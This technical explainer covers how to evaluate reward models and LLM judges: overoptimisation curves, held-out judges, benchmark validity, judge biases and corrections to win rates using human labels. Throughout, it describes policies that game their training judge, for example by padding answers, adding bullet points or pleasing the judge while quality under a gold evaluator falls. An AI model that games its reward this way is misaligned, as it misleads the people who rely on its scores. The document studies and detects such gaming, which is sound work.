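Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold evaluator and judges of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each judge, they recorded the highest gold gain that best-of-*n* reached with *n* up to 8,192. For the smallest judge, a curve in √(ln *M*) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for √*M* and 57.1% for *M* itself. A curve in ln *M* explained 99.0%, and a statistical test could not distinguish it from the proposed √(ln *M*) curve. The results are therefore strong evidence that the gain grows slowly with *M*, but weaker evidence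 for the square root.

The fit is also a little surprising, because the theory assumes that comparisons give no information about answers outside the dataset, while the experiment measured gains on entirely new prompts and answers. The paper interprets *p* loosely as how well the data generalise between prompts. The formula describes where the gain levels off but doesn't predict a fall, and the experiment used best-of-*n* and reweighted samples from the reference model instead of training a policy. The formula is best used to scale a budget that already works. If quality peaked at 6 nats with 10,000 comparisons, about 8 nats would be a sensible first guess with 100,000, but it would still need to be checked.

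### A falling gold rating in 2026

The judges in all these experiments with a separate reward model gave a single number. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (October 2026), Raychev, Lile and Rafailov studied judges that write out a verdict. They used an online form of DPO to train policies to write short stories. The policy keeps generating new pairs of stories, and the judge picks the better one of each pair.

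Every ten steps they saved the policy's stories and rated them on the Elo scale, once with the training judge and once with a gold evaluator. Elo ratings come from chess and follow the Bradley-Terry formula in different units, so that a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. In one run, the policy and the judge each had 4 billion parameters, and the judge reasoned before giving its verdict:

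| Rated by | Step 320 | Step 460 | Implied win rate of step 460 over step 320 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training judge | 1,808 | 1,972 | 72% |
| Gold evaluator | 803 | 502 | 15% |

The two rows come from separate fits, so numbers can be compared within a row but not across rows, as with 1,808 and 803. The two rows change in opposite directions.

Some of the fall in the gold rating is probably noise. Step 320 had this run's highest gold rating, and the highest of many noisy ratings is usually too high. The rating dropped from 577 at step 450 to 502 ten steps later, so neighbouring ratings can differ by 75 points. The fall of 301 points is much larger, but it comes from a single run.

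The gold evaluator is itself a 32-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit votes. It agrees with 79% of the labels derived from those votes on human-written stories. Raychev and colleagues did not measure its agreement with people on the policy's stories, which may be quite different. The falling gold rating is therefore good evidence that the training judge's score had stopped tracking the gold evaluator's, but weaker evidence that readers would have liked the later stories less.

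Their other runs show an exception to the usual advice to keep the KL penalty strong. With a judge that gave only a verdict, reducing β from 0.1 to 0.002 raised the best gold rating from 357 to 1,122. The recorded divergences at those points were only 0.06 and 0.89 nats, although smoothing makes these figures imprecise. The policies had probably not reached the peak, and before the peak a weaker penalty lets a policy improve faster. A penalty that is too strong can prevent most of the available improvement.

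Raychev and colleagues found that larger policies peaked earlier when the judge reasoned first: at about step 130 with 8 billion parameters, step 320 with 4 billion, and near the end of the run for the smallest two. Gao and colleagues found that policy size hardly changed the peak, but they measured KL divergence rather than training steps. The two findings may be consistent, because a larger policy might move further with each step.

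### Two judges, two rising curves, one collapse

Nothing in the training judge's own curve need look wrong. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy with two different judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B. Both judges write an explanation before their verdict, and they perform almost identically on three common benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Accuracy: Qwen3-14B | Accuracy: RRM-32B | Unsound reasons: Qwen3-14B | Unsound reasons: RRM-32B |
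|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| RewardBench 2 | 87.9% | 88.5% | 20.1% | 36.7% |
| PPE-Preference | 65.2% | 65.1% | 36.9% | 62.4% |

For each training prompt, the judge compared the policy's answer with a fixed answer from another model, and the policy received +1 for a win and −1 otherwise. The reward rose steadily with both judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B. Lai and colleagues also tested the policies regularly on maths, science, code, instruction following and general conversation. On these tests, the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on average, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

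Lai and colleagues attribute the collapse to verdicts that are right for the wrong reasons. In their example, a user is upset about a failed presentation, and the judge correctly prefers the kinder answer but gives its bullet points as the reason. A policy trained on that judge could learn to add bullet points. The right-hand columns show the share of correct verdicts whose explanations missed the real reason, as assessed by Gemini 3 Pro. RRM-32B missed the real reason much more often on every benchmark.

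The explanation is plausible, but two training runs aren't enough to establish it. The judges differ in size and training as well as in their reasons, and Gemini 3 Pro also wrote the reference explanations. Unlimited padding is an unlikely cause, because the training setup penalised answers once they were 40% to 60% longer than the fixed answer, with the threshold depending on the fixed answer's length.

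Even the successful policy's gains all came from the three conversation benchmarks. Its average over eight benchmarks rose from 53.9 to 59.1, but it lost between 0.3 and 3.5 points on each of the five tests of maths, science, code and instruction following. A policy can win more comparisons while getting slightly worse at tasks with checkable answers, and an average across tasks will not show this.

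### Comparing checkpoints

An evaluator needs scores from throughout training, not just the final policy's score, to tell whether an earlier policy was better.

1. Save the policy at regular intervals, starting with the reference model. Save more often early on, since quality can peak in the first quarter of a pass through the data.
2. Sample answers from every checkpoint to the same held-out prompts, with the same settings.
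3. Score all the answers with the training judge and with a held-out judge, and divide each judge's gains by the standard deviation of its scores for the reference model.
4. Estimate each checkpoint's KL divergence from the reference model and plot both gains against it.
5. Look for the point where the held-out judge's curve flattens or turns down while the training judge's keeps rising.
6. Read the answers with the highest training scores, and the ones on which the two judges disagree most.

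Suppose the two judges give these gains:

| KL divergence | Training judge | Held-out judge | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 0.61 |
| 9 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 0.48 |
| 16 | 3.5 | 1.2 | 0.34 |
| 25 | 4.3 | 0.7 | 0.16 |

The held-out gain is lower from the first row, as expected, because selection on independent errors produces a smaller gain under another judge. If that were the only cause, the ratio of held-out gain to training gain would stay about the same. A falling ratio shows that each further point from the training judge brings a smaller gain under the held-out judge. From 16 to 25 nats, the training judge's score rises by 0.8 and the held-out judge's falls by 0.5.

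The evaluator should compute the standard error of the difference between checkpoints from paired prompts, as for the mean gain. If the standard error is 0.08, chance could explain the fall from 1.3 to 1.2 but not the fall from 1.3 to 0.7. Using half of the prompts to find the peak and the other half to measure the fall avoids exaggerating its size. The checkpoint at 4 nats may be a better choice than the one at 9, since it keeps most of the gain and has moved much less from the reference model.

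Reading the answers often shows what has gone wrong sooner than another set of scores would. Gao and colleagues print the best-of-*n* answers to one riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", with a small training judge:

| *n* | Chosen answer | Training judge | Gold evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something for stirring or moving liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
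| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole in rock | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The correct answer appears at *n* = 10, but larger values of *n* replace it with wrong answers that are longer and sound more technical. Gold scores for a single prompt fluctuate, so the overall decline is visible only in averages over many prompts.

Some faults are visible only across answers to different prompts. In one of Raychev and colleagues' runs, 94% of the stories from the checkpoint with the highest gold rating began with the same line. A judge that compares two stories for one prompt cannot detect this, but a few lines of code can count repeated openings.

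### When both judges share an error

In the riddle, the gold evaluator also scored the pothole above the sponge. If it had been the held-out judge, selecting from 30,000 answers would have appeared to improve the result. Comparing checkpoints can reveal only errors that the two judges don't share.

The earlier formula shows how much a shared error can hide. Let the true variance again be 1, and let each judge's error have a variance of 0.5. If the errors are independent, an answer that scores 3 above average with the training judge scores 2 above average with the held-out judge, which is its expected true quality. If the errors have a covariance of *c*, the expected held-out score is

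$$3\times\frac{1+c}{1.5}$$

If the two judges' errors have a correlation of one half, *c* is 0.25 and the held-out score is 2.5, so the comparison detects only half of the exaggeration. If their errors are identical, the held-out score is 3 and the curves never separate.

Judges often share sources of error. Raychev and colleagues built the gold evaluator, the training judges and the policies from one family of models, and used the gold evaluator's labels to train the judges. One of their main results was that training with verdict-only judges produced better stories than training with judges that reason. When they checked this with a much larger model from the same family, it picked the verdict-only side in 42 of 80 comparisons, which is too close to half to confirm the result.

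Averaging several judges doesn't remove an error that they all make. Monteiro Paes and colleagues proved that the gap in quality between a policy trained on the average of *n* judges and one trained on the true reward shrinks as 1/√*n*. Their proof requires the judges' errors on every answer to average to zero, and they leave systematic bias to future work.

A held-out judge that starts from a different base model and was trained on different people's preferences is less likely to share the training judge's errors. When the two judges' scores diverge, the held-out judge can still be the one that is wrong, because it too may be scoring answers unlike any it was trained on. Tasks with checkable answers, where they exist, avoid this problem, and Lai and colleagues used them to find losses that the reward curves did not show.

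For everything else, people have to compare the answers. They need to compare only the last checkpoint with the one the held-out judge rated highest, because the main question is whether the training between them made the answers worse. With 200 prompts and one comparison for each, a 60% win rate for the earlier checkpoint would be nearly three standard errors above 50%, which is enough to conclude that the later training made the answers worse in the raters' view.

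## Testing the judge itself: accuracy, consistency and agreement with people

A judge that always preferred the longer of two answers would be consistent, but a policy could keep winning under it just by padding its answers. LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* (2024) included a baseline called NaiveVerbosityModel, which apparently goes by length alone. On hard prompts, it agreed with 59.8% of the human votes from LMArena's website, where people vote blind between two models' answers. That was a higher rate than five of the trained reward models achieved. On questions with checkable answers, the baseline preferred the correct answer only 46% of the time.

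A judge can therefore do well on one of these properties and badly on another:

- *Ranking accuracy* is how often the judge scores the better answer highest in a test set.
- *Consistency* is whether its verdict stays the same when something irrelevant changes, such as the order of the answers or the random seed of the judge's own training.
- *Validity* is whether it is right about the answers in the comparison at hand, which come from one particular policy and its reference model.

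Public benchmarks measure accuracy. An evaluator can measure consistency without any labels, but validity takes human raters or tasks with checkable answers.

### What RewardBench 2 tests

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) gives a judge four answers to each prompt instead of the original RewardBench's two. Usually only one is right, so guessing scores 25% instead of 50%. The 1,865 prompts cover factual errors, precise instructions ("answer without the letter u"), maths, safety, staying on topic, and ties. About 70% are previously unreleased questions from real users, which reduces the chance that a judge has seen them in training.

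Leading judges scored at least 20 points lower than on the original benchmark, partly because of the format. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves with the same spread, a judge that orders 90% of pairs correctly would pick the right answer out of four only about 78% of the time.

A judge's accuracy can also vary widely between domains. The top judge in the published table, an 8-billion-parameter reward model from the Skywork series, averaged 84.1% but scored 98.4% on staying on topic and 66.3% on precise instructions. If the policy was trained to improve instruction following, the 66.3% score is the relevant one.

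The ties domain is useful for comparing variances because it contains questions with several equally good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A judge does well if it scores every right answer above every wrong one and the gap between right and wrong is larger than the spread among the right answers. A judge that scores "red" far above "green" adds within-prompt variance that doesn't reflect a difference in quality.

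### How well accuracy predicts results

Malik and colleagues used each of 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 answers from one 8-billion-parameter model, on seven benchmarks. The reward models' RewardBench 2 scores predicted the results well. The researchers also used 17 of the reward models to train policies by PPO, starting from Tulu 3 8B SFT, which averaged 54.1 on their test suite. For PPO, RewardBench 2 scores only separated poor reward models from decent ones. Reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2 produced similar policies, roughly as good as a DPO model that scored 60.3 on the test suite.

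Some reward models with higher benchmark scores produced worse policies, and the main reason appears to be that the reward model and the policy had different training histories. Tulu and Llama 3.1 Instruct share a base model but differ in their later training. Reward models built on Llama Instruct often worked poorly for training the Tulu policy, and changing the KL penalty didn't fix this. Performance also dropped when the reward model was trained on different prompts than the policy. Malik and colleagues recommend applying a good reward model's training recipe to one's own model instead of downloading the reward model.

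For evaluation, I would use a judge from a different lineage than the policy, because a judge that shares the policy's lineage is more likely to share its errors. The PPO results come from the best intermediate checkpoint of each judge's runs, so they are little evidence of how soon overoptimisation would begin.

Ranking accuracy treats every mistake as equally bad. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, argue that many mistakes hardly affect training. A policy gradient method generally makes an answer more likely only if it scores above the policy's current average on that prompt. Their *harm-aware accuracy* therefore counts an example as correct if

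$$\max_k r(x,y_k^-)<\max\{r(x,y^+),\,\bar V(x)\}$$

where *y*⁺ is the better answer, the *y*⁻'s are the worse ones and *V̄*(*x*) is the policy's average score. Suppose that average is 2. A judge that gives the better answer 0.5 and the worse one 1.0 has made a mistake, but training will tend to move away from both answers, so the mistake doesn't count. It would count if the worse answer scored 3.

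They also prove, for a simplified policy with one prompt and exact gradients, that some of a judge's errors help training. If a policy often writes a mediocre answer worth 0.8 and rarely writes the best one, worth 1, training on the true rewards can get stuck on the mediocre answer for a very long time. A judge that wrongly gives the mediocre answer a very low score avoids this. That judge would still be bad for measuring the result, because it would badly underrate any policy that writes the mediocre answer.

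To test the measure, Shang and colleagues trained each of four language models three times with each of 13 reward models, using ArmoRM as the gold evaluator. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller test of whether judges can predict a particular user's preferences. LMArena had earlier used DPO to train one model with each of nine reward models and collected 12,190 blind votes on the results.

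| Measure of the judge | Judges | Result it should predict | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 score (Malik and colleagues) | 113 | Best-of-16 | Pearson 0.87 |
| Plain or harm-aware accuracy (Shang and colleagues) | 13 | Gold gain after reinforcement learning | Spearman below 0.4, sometimes negative |
| Accuracy on personal preferences (Ma and colleagues) | 6 | Best-of-16 | Spearman 0.26 |
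| Accuracy on personal preferences (Ma and colleagues) | 6 | Quality after PPO | Spearman 0.37 |
| Accuracy on human votes (LMArena) | 9 | Human votes after DPO | Pearson up to 0.80 |

The harm-aware version usually correlated better than plain accuracy, but the correlation was still weak. With 13 judges, the correlation between two unrelated rankings has a standard deviation of about 0.29, so even 0.4 could be due to chance. The evidence from Ma and colleagues is even weaker. With six judges, the correlation between two unrelated rankings would reach 0.26 about a third of the time and 0.37 about a quarter of the time. They defend the rankings with narrow confidence intervals for each judge's accuracy, but those intervals don't account for the small number of judges. This evidence is much too weak to support calling the benchmark a "faithful predictor" of results.

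LMArena's correlation of 0.80 is the highest of many it tried, so that figure is probably too high as well. The calculation gave most weight to each judge's weakest categories, which makes sense if policies exploit whatever a judge is worst at. Four of the nine judges produced policies that people rated about the same as the untrained starting model. The best judge's policy led that model by 38 Elo points, which implies a win rate of only about 55%.

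The result with 113 judges is much more reliable, but best-of-16 is the use most like the benchmark, because in both, the judge picks one answer from a fixed set.

### Why a weak judge can still compare models

One reward model in LMArena's data agreed with only 56.6% of individual votes on hard prompts, but its ranking of 20 language models had a Spearman correlation of 0.95 with the human ranking. Errors on individual pairs of responses can average out over thousands of pairs.

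If the policy truly wins 60% of comparisons, and a judge correctly labels 60% of its wins and 60% of its losses, the measured win rate is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52%. This understates the policy's lead but still ranks the right model first, and 5,000 pairs are enough to distinguish 52% from 50%.

When comparing two models, how a judge's errors are split between them can matter more than how many errors it makes. Suppose a judge recognises 70% of the policy's wins but only 50% of its losses. A policy that truly wins 30% of comparisons then gets a reported win rate of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7, or 56%. This judge is right about 56% of the pairs, not much less than the other judge's 60%, but it favours the wrong model, and adding more pairs would only make the wrong result look more certain.

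### Unfamiliar answers and changed wording

A policy and its reference model answer the same prompts, so what changes during training is the answers. Unfortunately, reward models seem to be more sensitive to unfamiliar answers than to unfamiliar prompts. In 2023, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, tested a small reward model on English summaries and then translated the prompts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German:

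| Translated | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Prompts | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| Answers | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Both | 64.4% | 19.8% |

The calibration error is the average gap between the judge's stated confidence and its accuracy. With translated answers, the judge's accuracy fell, but its confidence did not fall as much.

LeVine and colleagues also tried to detect unfamiliar answers from the scores alone, using −ln(*e*^*r*₁ + *e*^*r*₂), where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the two answers' scores. This measure ranked a pair with translated answers as more unfamiliar than an ordinary pair only 73% of the time. When set to catch 95% of the translated pairs, it also flagged 71% of the ordinary ones. A likely weakness is that the formula depends on the judge's offset for each prompt.

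*Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 judges with ten kinds of change that should not affect which answer is better. Five changed the prompt, such as by adding typos or a meaningless web link, and the rest changed the answers, such as by translating them or substituting synonyms. For each pair of answers, the study measured how much the judge's confidence in the better one fell.

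A judge can become less confident without becoming less accurate. If its confidence in the right answer drops from 90% to 80%, it still scores that answer higher, but under the Bradley-Terry formula the score gap shrinks from 2.2 to 1.4. This change would show up in a mean gain but not in accuracy.

On chat prompts, 22 of the 26 judges had a statistically significant loss of confidence under at least one change. Translation affected all 22, and synonyms affected 20. The results table marks 15 judges as failing under both prompt changes and answer changes, but the number in the text is 21. ArmoRM, the gold evaluator in several experiments described earlier, had no significant loss under any of the prompt changes but lost confidence with synonyms and translation.

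It is harder to tell how serious these losses are, because Zang and colleagues divide the average fall by the standard deviation of the falls. If a judge lost about one percentage point per pair, with a standard deviation of one point, the effect size would be 1. That is larger than any in their chat table, yet a fall of one point would hardly matter in practice.

They also trained policies with ten of the judges, once in ordinary conditions and once with similar changes to prompts and answers. The more confidence a judge had lost in the audit, the worse its second policy did against its first, with a Spearman correlation of −0.881. But they had picked five low-risk and five high-risk judges. If the two groups separated completely but the order within each were random, the correlation would still average about −0.76. The experiment therefore supports a difference between the extremes but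 provides much less evidence about judges in the middle.

### Asking again, and training the judge again

A scalar reward model should give the same answer nearly the same score every time, but a language model that samples its verdicts may give different verdicts on repeated calls. If it prefers answer A with probability *q* on each call, two calls disagree with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*), which is 18% when *q* is 0.9.

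If the judge picks answer A in 90% of calls, taking the majority of three calls would raise that to 97%. This helps if A is the better answer, but if A is worse, the judge makes the same mistake more often. Running the judge at temperature 0 has a similar effect, because it removes the visible disagreement and leaves the bias.

Retraining a judge can also change the score it gives to the same answer. Banerjee and colleagues show that ten reward models gave widely varying scores to one correct answer about who created Superman. Across four sets of benchmark prompts, they report in their appendix that the variance of the ten scores for a single answer ranged from 3 to 14, with an average above 4. A variance of 4 means a standard deviation of 2 points. The figure caption gives different values, with a maximum of 10 and medians above 3.81.

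The paper describes its ten reward models as independently trained, but they are separate output layers on one shared network. The researchers first trained a complete reward model, then froze the network and trained only the output layers, which have 2,048 parameters each. All ten will therefore miss anything the frozen network fails to represent. Models from ten complete training runs might disagree more.

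Much of the disagreement may come from the offset for each prompt, explained earlier, but the judges also differed in how far apart they scored better and worse answers. An evaluator with several judges should therefore compare their standardised mean gains instead of their raw scores.

Disagreement between judges can show only the errors they don't share. Suppose each judge's error on an answer is the sum of a part common to all the judges, with variance σ_c², and a part of its own, with variance σ_u². The average of *n* judges then has an error variance of

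$$\sigma_c^2+\frac{\sigma_u^2}{n}$$

With σ_c² = 1, σ_u² = 4 and ten judges, the variance is 1.4 and the standard deviation is about 1.2. The judges' disagreement reflects only the second term, 0.4, so estimating the standard deviation from it would give about 0.6. The average of a hundred judges would appear almost perfectly reliable but still have a standard deviation of about 1.

If three judges built on the same base model give gains of about 0.3 and a fourth, built on a different base model, gives 0.02, the disagreement is more informative than the average of 0.23. Someone should then read the answers.

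### Position, length and self-preference

*Position bias* is a preference for whichever answer comes first, or whichever comes second. Ma and colleagues shuffle the order of the answers at random, which prevents the bias from systematically favouring one side but doesn't measure it. Judging every pair in both orders shows how large the bias is.

Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of answers, each in both orders. The policy wins 45 pairs in both orders and loses 30 in both. In the other 25, the judge prefers whichever answer comes first. The policy's win rate is therefore 70% when its answer is first and 45% when it is second. Averaging the two gives 57.5%, the same as counting the 25 inconsistent pairs as ties, whereas an evaluator who always put the policy's answer first would have reported 70%.

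*Length bias* is harder to isolate, because the length correction described earlier doesn't separate useful text from padding. An evaluator can test for it by adding repetitive sentences to a few hundred of the reference model's answers and scoring them again. If 50 extra tokens raise the score by 0.1 reference standard deviations and the policy's answers are 100 tokens longer on average, length alone could explain about 0.2 standard deviations of the policy's gain. This assumes that the effect is proportional to length and that the artificial padding resembles what the policy writes. The same test works for headings, bullet points or a confident tone.

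*Self-preference* is a language model's tendency to favour its own answers or those of closely related models. When the policy and the reference model come from the same family, a judge's self-preference should affect both and largely cancel. It won't cancel if the policy learned from text the judge wrote or from the judge's verdicts, because that training makes the policy more similar to the judge than the reference model is. The evaluator can check for this by comparing the policy's win rate according to the judge with its win rate according to people on the same pairs, then repeating this with a judge from another family. If only the related judge rates the policy higher than people do, self-preference is a plausible explanation, though the two judges may differ in other ways.

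### A blind comparison with people

For tasks without checkable answers, the most direct check on the judge's validity is to compare its verdicts with those of human raters. The evaluator draws a random sample of the prompts used in the main comparison and, for each prompt, takes one answer from each model, generated with the same settings. Raters see the two answers in random order, without the models' names or the judge's verdicts, and decide which is better using the same criteria as the judge.

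The sample of pairs sent to people has to be random. If people labeled only the pairs on which two judges disagree, the error rates would be far too high for the whole set. If the evaluator oversamples those pairs, each pair needs a weight to compensate.

Having two people rate some of the same pairs shows how much agreement to expect from a judge. If two raters agree on 70% of pairs, and both have the same chance of voting with the majority view on every pair, that chance is about 82%. A judge that always predicted the majority view would then agree with about 82% of single votes, so 75% agreement would be quite good. In LMArena's 2024 data, the best judges reached about 69% on hard prompts, and disagreement among the voters may partly explain why they didn't score higher.

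### Correcting the win rate

With human verdicts on the same pairs, the evaluator can estimate the judge's errors separately for each direction. Let *s* be the share of the policy's true wins that the judge recognises, and *t* the share of its true losses. Leaving ties aside, a true win rate *w* produces an observed win rate of

$$p=s\,w+(1-t)(1-w)$$

because the judge also counts a share 1 − *t* of the losses as wins. Solving for *w* gives

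$$w=\frac{p+t-1}{s+t-1}$$

If the observed win rate is 60%, and the judge recognises 75% of true wins and 70% of true losses, then

$$w=\frac{0.60+0.70-1}{0.75+0.70-1}=\frac{0.30}{0.45}\approx 0.67$$

The policy's true win rate is about 67%, so its lead is larger than the judge's verdicts indicated. Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The formula becomes unreliable when *s* + *t* is close to 1, because the judge is then hardly better than guessing.

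The correction depends on *s* and *t* being right for these two models. Suppose the 75% and 70% came from a public set of other models' answers, but the policy has learned a style that the judge overrates. On the policy's answers, the judge correctly labels 85% of wins but only 50% of losses. The observed 60% then corresponds to a true win rate of (0.60 + 0.50 − 1)/(0.85 + 0.50 − 1), or 29%, but the evaluator would report 67%.

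Such a shift is to be expected if the policy trained on this judge or a similar one.

A judge's error rate also depends on how close in quality the two answers are. Ma and colleagues graded their trained policies with a language model that agreed with human ratings on 97.5% of benchmark pairs. But people had rated the better answers in those pairs about 4.9 out of 5 for meeting the user's wishes, and the worse ones about 1.5. The policies were trained from one small model, so their answers probably differed much less, and the grader's error rate on them could be far higher than 2.5%.

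### How much the judge adds to human labels

Measuring *s* and *t* on the right answers requires human verdicts on those answers, and those verdicts already give a direct estimate of the win rate. This raises the question of what the judge's extra verdicts contribute.

Suppose people have compared 200 random pairs, and the judge has compared those pairs and 5,000 more, each from a different prompt. The true win rate is 67%, and the judge's error rates are the ones in the first example. One way to combine the verdicts is

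$$\hat w=\bar h+\lambda\,(\bar J-\bar j)$$

where *h̄* is the human win rate on the 200 pairs, *j̄* is the judge's win rate on the same pairs and *J̄* is its win rate on the 5,000. If the judge finds more wins in the large set than in the small one, the 200 pairs were probably unlucky for the policy, and the formula raises the estimate. The weight λ sets how far to trust this adjustment. With λ = 0, the formula ignores the judge. With λ = 1, it takes the judge's win rate on the large set and adds the average difference between people and judge on the small one.

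The typical results would be:

| Method | Estimate | Standard error (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, 5,000 pairs | 60% | 0.7 | 59% to 61% |
| People alone, 200 pairs | 67% | 3.3 | 60% to 73% |
| Error-rate correction, treating *s* and *t* as exact | 67% | 1.5 | 64% to 70% |
| Error-rate correction, with *s* and *t* estimated from the 200 pairs | 67% | 7.1 | 53% to 81% |
| Combined, λ = 1 | 67% | 3.7 | 59% to 74% |
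| Combined, best λ (about 0.4) | 67% | 3.0 | 61% to 73% |

Using the judge alone gives the narrowest interval, but that interval is wrong. The error-rate correction looks precise only if the uncertainty in *s* and *t* is ignored. With that uncertainty included, the correction is less than half as precise as using the human verdicts directly, because it uses them only to measure the judge and discards the information they contain about the win rate. The correction makes more sense when *s* and *t* come from a much larger set of labels, but it is least trustworthy when those labels are for other models' answers, as they usually are in such a set.

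Even the best combination narrows the interval only slightly. The 5,000 judge verdicts are worth about 44 extra human ones. In general, a very large number of judge verdicts multiplies the effective number of human labels by at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

where ρ is the correlation between the human and judge verdicts. Here ρ is 0.43 and the limit is 1.23. If the judge recognised 90% of both wins and losses, ρ would be 0.78 and the limit about 2.6, so 200 human labels could do the work of more than 500.

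The evaluator can estimate λ from the labelled pairs by dividing the covariance of the human and judge verdicts by the variance of the judge's verdicts, then reducing the result slightly because the large set is finite. With only a few dozen labels, this estimate is unreliable, and the usual formula may give an interval that is too narrow. A new checkpoint needs new labels, because the difference between human and judge verdicts may have changed with the policy.

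All of these intervals treat the human verdicts as correct. If raters prefer longer or more confident answers without checking them, a larger human sample will only measure that preference more precisely. The length baseline's 60% agreement with voters suggests this is a real risk. Giving raters enough time and the means to check facts would help, as would including some prompts whose answers a program can verify.
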